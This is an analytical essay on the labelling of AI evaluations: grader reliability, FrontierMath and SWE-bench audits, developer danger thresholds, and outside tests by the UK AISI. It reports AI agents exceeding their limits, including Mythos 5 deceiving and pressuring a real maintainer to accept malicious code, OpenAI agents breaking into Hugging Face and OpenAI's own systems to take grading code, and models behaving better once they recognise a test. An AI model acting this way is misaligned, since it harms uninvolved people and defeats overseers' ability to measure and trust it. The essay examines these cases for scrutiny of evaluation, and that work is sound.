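OpenAI has since changed both its tests and its models. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes mental health benchmarks in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. Long simulated conversations are closer than single questions to the cases that worry clinicians. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant too in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026). In its safety overview of the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model gave safer replies than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests,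 some from real traffic and some from people hired or asked to attack the model. OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be directly comparable, so these results can't be combined with the earlier 92% to show a trend.

Courts may apply another standard. OpenAI says a court has coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. A judge or jury there would not have to follow the company's taxonomies when deciding whether a reply was acceptable.

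### What agreement between graders is worth

A model grader costs little to run and can score thousands of replies, more than a panel of clinicians would have time to read. The usual evidence that it works is how often it agrees with people or with other models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

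Some agreement happens by chance, and the amount depends on how often graders give each verdict. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means graders agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. In Anthropic's test, the six models' average score was about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). On that assumption, 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.56. The clinicians' kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they rated half the replies as bad, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they rated a fifth as bad. OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair" but does not publish the share of replies they rated as bad.

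Claude and GPT-5 graded with the same rubric, so their agreement is not evidence that the rubric is right. Their agreement may also reflect similar habits learned from similar training text. Anthropic compared the two graders' overall scores and found a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness. Llama 4 probably accounts for much of that correlation, because it scored far below the other five models, which were all between 89% and 97%.

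Graders may also prefer replies written by their own model family. Anthropic's results are evidence against a strong preference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini and Grok above itself. A small preference could still have changed the order of the top four, which were only three points apart.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and Claude differed most in their grading of Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only noted that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. Anthropic suggests that the two models weighted parts of the rubric differently, so a low score for Llama 4 depends partly on how the grader interprets "even-handed".

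When a developer trains a model towards the same standard that the grader applies, the model may learn to avoid the faults the grader catches and keep the ones it misses. Suppose an old model gives bad replies 30% of the time and the grader catches 90% of them, for a measured rate of 27%. The new model gives bad replies 20% of the time, but the grader catches only half of them, for a measured rate of 10%. Bad replies have fallen by a third, but the developer reports a fall of 63%. OpenAI's clinicians reported smaller improvements than most of its automated measures showed. This effect could explain the difference, but so could the different baselines.

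When experts disagree, a developer can't validate a grader by checking whether it matches "the experts". Suppose every reply really is good or bad, and two clinicians who make independent mistakes agree 74% of the time. Each is then right about 85% of the time, so even a perfect grader would agree with either of them only that often. A better method is to have several clinicians rate the same replies without knowing which model wrote them, then leave out one clinician at a time and compare how often that clinician and the grader each match the majority of the others. A grader that does about as well as the clinicians is a reasonable substitute for one more clinician.

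The developer should do this separately for each model, because a grader more lenient towards one will distort the comparison. It should also report separate scores for the replies on which all the clinicians agreed. If the new model scores higher on those replies, that improvement doesn't depend on whose judgment prevailed where they disagreed.

Developers also have to decide when to overrule a grader. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, while an earlier model in the same table scored 0.943. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, and its policies allow such translations. It was honest to leave the score in the table and add a note. But a developer has more reason to investigate a surprisingly low score than a surprisingly high one. If it corrects only the mistakes that count against its model, its results will drift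 upwards even if every correction is right.

### FrontierMath: a benchmark with a silent sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Unlike judgments about political slant, the answers do not depend on who is asking, and a computer can usually check them. It still mattered who paid for the problems and who could see them.

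Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI used these figures in its marketing, according to The Decoder. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement.

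Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising as a holdout set for independent tests. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

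Epoch AI gave two seemingly conflicting accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians about its funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post that the contract "specifically prevented" it from disclosing the source of the funding. Epoch AI later stated that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI could say that the sponsor was an AI company but not name it. Besiroglu said that some mathematicians had heard that an AI lab was providing funding, but that they had not been told systematically, and called this a mistake.

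Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by using the test to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a company has 20 versions of equal ability that would each solve 20% of 250 problems on average. Their scores will vary by luck, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 25%. If the company releases that version and reports that score, it overstates the model's ability by about five points, and competitors without the problems cannot do the same. OpenAI staff have denied using the problems to guide the development of o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test with the holdout set.

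The answer key also had errors that outsiders could not easily have found. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final share at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model's score rose after the corrections, and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. The higher scores mean the errors had mostly counted against the models, including OpenAI's, so they are no sign that the sponsor had tilted the benchmark in its own favour. Keeping the problems private stops models from memorising them, but it also left few people able to spot the errors. It took about a year and a half for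 anyone to notice that more than two in five problems were faulty.

The old errors could still help check the earlier scores. If a model gave the same wrong answers as the faulty key on problems where those mistakes are hard to make by accident, it had probably been exposed to the key. Epoch AI could look for such matches in the answers it has on file.

### SWE-bench Verified: OpenAI selects the tasks, then withdraws

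SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each task comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model sees a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its own fix satisfies automatic tests that it can't see. Those tests are the ground truth, and programmers wrote most of them to check one particular fix, not to grade other fixes.

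OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, one of the risks it monitors before release, but it found that many of the tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. It then worked with SWE-bench's creators to choose 500 of the remaining tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

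Changing only the tasks raised the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's own model, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from easier tasks. Developers had estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with 9% of the selected ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the selection had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI published every label and the rubric behind them, so others could check the selection. It said it wanted a better test because one that understates what a model can do is dangerous if the company relies on it to spot risks.

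Developers across the industry reported scores on SWE-bench Verified until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the remaining tasks were still faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of these had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

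The 59.4% is a share of only the hard tasks, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the remaining gap was too small to show much about which model was better.

OpenAI's second reason was that models had seen the answers in training. The projects are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and each reproduced details of at least some fixes or descriptions, sometimes word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

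The audit covered only tasks that a model tended to fail. It could find tests that reject correct fixes, but it was much less likely to find tests that accept bad ones, since a model would usually pass those. Correcting just the errors such an audit finds can only raise the models' scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later in 2026 audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. In others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

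This second audit also allows a direct comparison of AI and human reviewers, because two separate reviews covered the same 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. In one, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and escalated their disagreements.

| Share of the 731 tasks | AI agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
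|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Broken mainly because the tests let incomplete fixes pass | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Most of the gap between the two reviews comes from tests that are too lenient, which inflate a model's score. The engineers found more than twice as many of these as the AI-led review did. OpenAI describes the AI-led review as conservative because it undercounted problems, but missing lenient tests means understating how much published scores are inflated. A developer that used only AI reviewers to clean up its benchmarks would tend to remove the unfair failures and leave many of the unfair passes.

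### The developers' case

OpenAI withdrew two benchmarks it had recommended, one of which it had helped create, and voluntarily published its findings in enough detail for critics to use against it. If it had wanted only good publicity, it could have kept quoting its scores.

Developers also know things about their models that outsiders don't. OpenAI can see which kinds of conversation go wrong, and it could base its tests on them. Existing tests of political bias, such as the Political Compass questionnaire, often use multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI reasonably objects that few people talk to ChatGPT that way. OpenAI says it also held feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations across the political spectrum, but it does not say in that account whether the sessions changed any definition.

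Somebody had to write the first definition. Anthropic points out that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. Waiting for agreement would have meant releasing models without a test. This argument is strongest for replies to people in distress, where a flawed measure in October 2025 was much better than none. It is weaker for politics, because the Stanford researchers had published a test with a different definition five months before OpenAI published its own. It also does not explain why a company should keep controlling the definition once others have proposed alternatives.

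The remaining argument is that other people can contest a published rubric. Anthropic released its questions and the instructions for its grader, and invited others to rerun the test with different settings. A critic can replace Claude with another grader, remove the system prompts, or add a criterion, and see whether the ranking changes. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the reported share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%.

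OpenAI's political test is harder to contest. Its announcement gives the five definitions, ten sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which is enough to dispute the definitions but not to repeat the test. OpenAI's estimates from real traffic are harder still to contest, because they rest on private conversations that the company has good reason not to publish. An outsider who rejects OpenAI's idea of political bias, or of a good reply to a suicidal user, can write a better rubric but can't find out how it would change the 0.01% or 65% figures.

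## Danger thresholds and safety incidents judged by the developer

Frontier AI developers also use tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework that sets out levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and what the company will do when a model reaches one. The developer that wrote the thresholds also labels each one "reached" or "not reached", and it may have to delay a valuable product if it records "reached".

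### From test scores to a danger rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. In the April 2025 text, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

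Nobody can test that definition directly, because that would mean letting an unreleased model attack real power stations and banks. OpenAI's staff instead choose substitute exercises, such as attacks on practice networks, and judge whether the results come close enough to the definition. The exercises are proxy labels, in the same way that arrests are a proxy for offending.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

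Anthropic's arrangements are similar. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what counted as sufficiently far. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects company directors.

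The first version of the policy, from 2023, had a stricter rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings in more than two years of use, and described the framework as voluntary. Less than five months later, the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is built around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and published Risk Reports. It includes rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access, so an outsider can criticise Anthropic's assessment of a model, but Anthropic still makes the assessment.

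Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs "early warning" tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels, and its own governance bodies approve the response.

Each of the three companies writes its own thresholds, picks the tests, judges the results and can amend the text. Some of this is hard to avoid. In 2023 nobody knew what the models of 2026 would be able to do, and a company that could never revise its thresholds would have to keep even its worst guesses. The risk is that a company will revise a threshold when one of its models is about to reach it.

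### Rules that change near a release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI handled the undecided case cautiously, treating the model as possibly dangerous because its tests had not shown otherwise, which created more work for the company. ShotSpotter's maker, by contrast, makes its product look better by counting an alert as gunfire unless a customer shows otherwise.

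Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened its safeguards. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, states without the earlier hedge that the model "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity".

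Within 28 days, OpenAI concluded that a model might be at the highest danger level in its framework, started to rewrite the rules for that level, and released the model. OpenAI kept the rating, which if anything became firmer. But the rating matters because of what it obliges OpenAI to do, and a company can change those obligations by rewriting its framework without changing the rating. OpenAI also had a good reason to rewrite the rules, since another of its unreleased models had just broken into an outside company's systems during a test.

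Anthropic made a smaller change at a similar moment in 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the range of insiders, such as employees, that its "ASL-3" security measures had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under those measures. Anyone checking on release day whether Anthropic met its own security standard would have had to use the new wording.

### An outside test of a Critical model

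The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest hacking exercise so far. In earlier exercises, the designers planted a route for an attacker to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route, and its designers had put it through a security review.

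GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve runs are few, but the model would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them if its real success rate were under about 78%.

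AISI considers that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, but the support is partial. OpenAI's definition refers to well-defended targets, whereas Zero Energy had no staff on watch to respond to an attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Success on one network falls short of the "many" real systems in the first half of the definition.

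Another outside test, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security firm Irregular, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top class, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the easy, medium and hard challenges. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect what is difficult for a model. Astra would have fallen below OpenAI's Critical threshold if the test had been solving an Elite challenge, but it scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark OpenAI chose.

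Agreement was also easy here because OpenAI had already given its model the highest rating. An outside check is most useful when a developer has decided that a model is below a threshold, because that is the more convenient verdict for the developer. AISI published its result almost three months after the first of the two models went on sale. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure raw ability, so the result has no bearing on whether the safeguards were good enough to justify a release, a decision that stayed with OpenAI.

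### The Mythos 5 incident, told twice

In July 2026, one of AISI's own tests went wrong. AISI had given several models a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A person rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

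AISI and Anthropic give different headline numbers for the same test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers every model in the test and counts unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers only Mythos 5 and counts 9 of 43 runs (21%). The other models together took such action in 1 of 79 runs. Anthropic chose the denominator that made its own model look worse, though it is also the right one for assessing that model.

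Both define the failure in nearly the same way. Anthropic describes unsanctioned actions as those that went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, which AISI set. But AISI had not written down everything it intended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also misconfigured the challenge so that it had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI had thought it unclear whether a model with safety training needed an explicit instruction not to deceive people.

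AISI therefore had a stake in the incident it was judging, because it would look better if the model, rather than the test, were to blame. Anthropic had the opposite interest. Each accepted some of the blame. AISI said that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident to some degree, according to The Record. Anthropic concluded that its model had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

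The fullest account is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, by AISI's own researchers, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). ("Alignment" means whether a model acts as its developers intend.) The paper addresses the objection that Mythos 5 honestly believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

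After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model would have scored well on a question-based safety test. Most of the other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, although for some the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

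Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI program because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers also use. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue, and they call this pattern "motivated reasoning". AISI's researchers compiled the list themselves, but they published it with their reasons, so Anthropic or anyone else can dispute an item.

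The evidence was shared more evenly than in most of the earlier cases. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and larger groups could read redacted ones. AISI also gave the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. However, Järviniemi and colleagues still lack important information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. They suspect that training rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks, but they describe their evidence as indirect for this reason.

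The developer controls this kind of access. After the incident, Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and kept a newer model out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A pause is defensible when a test has just reached the open internet, but it also prevented AISI from checking the new model before its release.

### How many incidents were there?

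Safety incidents have to be found before anyone can judge them, and a developer's own search can miss some. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across those transcripts while preparing material for METR, before METR's outside review began.

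Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents the search would miss, and a Claude model was judging other Claude models. An outsider could test the search by planting invented incidents among the transcripts, as Amazon did with its hidden claims. METR's agreement with Anthropic at least allows METR to look beyond the period of the incidents and to interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

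OpenAI had a larger incident that July, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, step by step.) METR studied what the agents did and wrote, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), describes a more serious act by five agents. On 19 July, they built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

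A report on how many agents misbehaved could therefore truthfully give 1,200, 700 or 5, depending on whether "misbehaved" means sending forbidden messages, attacking Hugging Face or breaking into OpenAI's own machines. The accounts are consistent with each other. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would be scored, which they would find in the grading code, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this motive from what the agents wrote, so it is less certain than the counts.

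*GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the model by the Italian technology firm noze, says METR traced the behaviour to agents looking for a way out of an impossible task. AISI's challenge had no apparent solution either, so the two test designers seem to have triggered similar behaviour by making the same mistake.

### Developers' tests and AISI's tests

After these incidents, the developers and AISI each built simulations to measure how often models would overstep their limits. AISI wrote 100 scenarios in which a model has failed at a hacking challenge and could try to attack an uninvolved outsider instead. The table counts the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider. OpenAI's test measures how often a model with a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope, and Anthropic's measures severely harmful actions.

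| Model | AISI's scenarios | The developer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 0.0% |

The columns measure different acts, so a gap between them does not mean that either tester made a mistake. Astra is much better than Sol on OpenAI's test but more than four times as bad on AISI's, which shows how little a single percentage reveals about a model's conduct. OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Less than four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra attempted such attacks in simulation more often than OpenAI's previous models.

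The developers also do not always choose the gentler test. In three of the four rows, the developer's own figure is the worse one. The exception is the model that OpenAI was about to sell. That is a reason for some suspicion, but OpenAI had also had time to train against the fault that the July incident exposed.

AISI's own results vary just as much with the choice of scenario. Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often attacked when the researchers replayed the original incident, but in the 100 new scenarios Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 seems to have held back mainly for practical reasons, because when it stopped short, its reasoning usually mentioned an obstacle, such as an account it could not create, rather than the harm. The label "did not attack" therefore includes models that could not find a way to attack as well as those that refused.

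### When a model recognises the test

All these figures share a weakness, regardless of who assigned the labels. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. If it does, its test behaviour is a poor proxy for its real behaviour, just as little crime in a PredPol box during a patrol is poor evidence of how much would occur without one.

The measured failure rate is an average of two rates:

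measured rate = a × (failure rate when the model recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of the situations it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured failure rate is 59%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate drops to 3% even if every run is labelled correctly, although the model is no safer in real use.

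Something like this may have happened with Claude. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs. Later Claude models attacked far less and mentioned the possibility much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether later models improved because of better training or awareness of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot separate the two explanations, so a near-zero attack rate for a recent Claude model is weak evidence that it is safe.

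A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra's 32% might therefore be too high. AISI still counts those attacks as failures, because they were outside the task whether or not the target existed. It left Astra out of the replays of the July incident because the model was too suspicious for the results to mean much.

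Researchers cannot just discard the runs in which a model recognised the test, because they have no reliable way to identify those runs either. They look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned the possibility while it worked, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those guesses, so the true rate of recognition could be between the two observed rates or outside them. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of evidence come from the model under investigation and that they have no clear way to verify it.

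More realistic tests would help, but they can be riskier. Mythos 5 encountered a real maintainer in July because AISI had connected the test to the real internet, which it no longer does as standard. A sealed simulation is safer but probably easier for a model to recognise as a test. Using an independent evaluator doesn't prevent this either. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform, and despite precautions the agent worked out AISI's name and inferred who was operating it.

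Tests of ability are less distorted by a model knowing it is being tested, at least when it succeeds. The model can fail on purpose, but it cannot fake taking over a well-defended network, so the Zero Energy result is more reliable than any of the percentages in the table. Successes still need checking, because in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

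Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also mention one in real use. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test should count for much less.

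## What happens when someone else sets the standard

Outside testers such as AISI often report different figures from developers, but they usually run different tests as well, so the comparison can't show how much independence itself matters. Older fields have better evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors but kept the pollution limits the same. American hospitals have rescored a commercial sepsis alarm under definitions that its vendor did not choose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on photographs that it does not share with the vendors.

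### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits of heavily polluting factories in 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would cost about 40,000. So many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

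Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said;
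- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

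The pattern was similar across all the pollutants. These approximate figures come from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%. Better auditors do not explain the change, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to.

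A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so owners had good reason to worry about an honest report. More truthful audits might reduce pollution much less where nobody acts on them.

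The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment, and repeat measurements would achieve little if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but it does not come from random assignment. Copying only the central fund might not produce an 80% improvement.

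The legal limits stayed the same, and the engineers and auditors measured the same pollutants in the same way. The experiment is therefore evidence about who should assign labels, not about who should define them. Auditors had often made up readings, which a second visit with the same equipment can expose, but such a visit would not expose a favourable definition. Edgeworth's audit of ShotSpotter would still have produced a result of about 97% if a central fund had paid for it and the auditors had used the company's definition of an error.

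### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. Epic also offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. Epic reported that the first version had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (AUC is the ranking measure also used to test OxRec).

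Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, got 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to two differences in definition. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

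The Michigan team examined 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to ACDIS's *Roughly 10% discrepancy in software sepsis prediction model, JAMA says*, the team's definition of sepsis combined the federal criteria for tracking it with a second rule, which required a diagnosis code, two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ damage within six hours. The team also left out scores that came too late to serve as a warning. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

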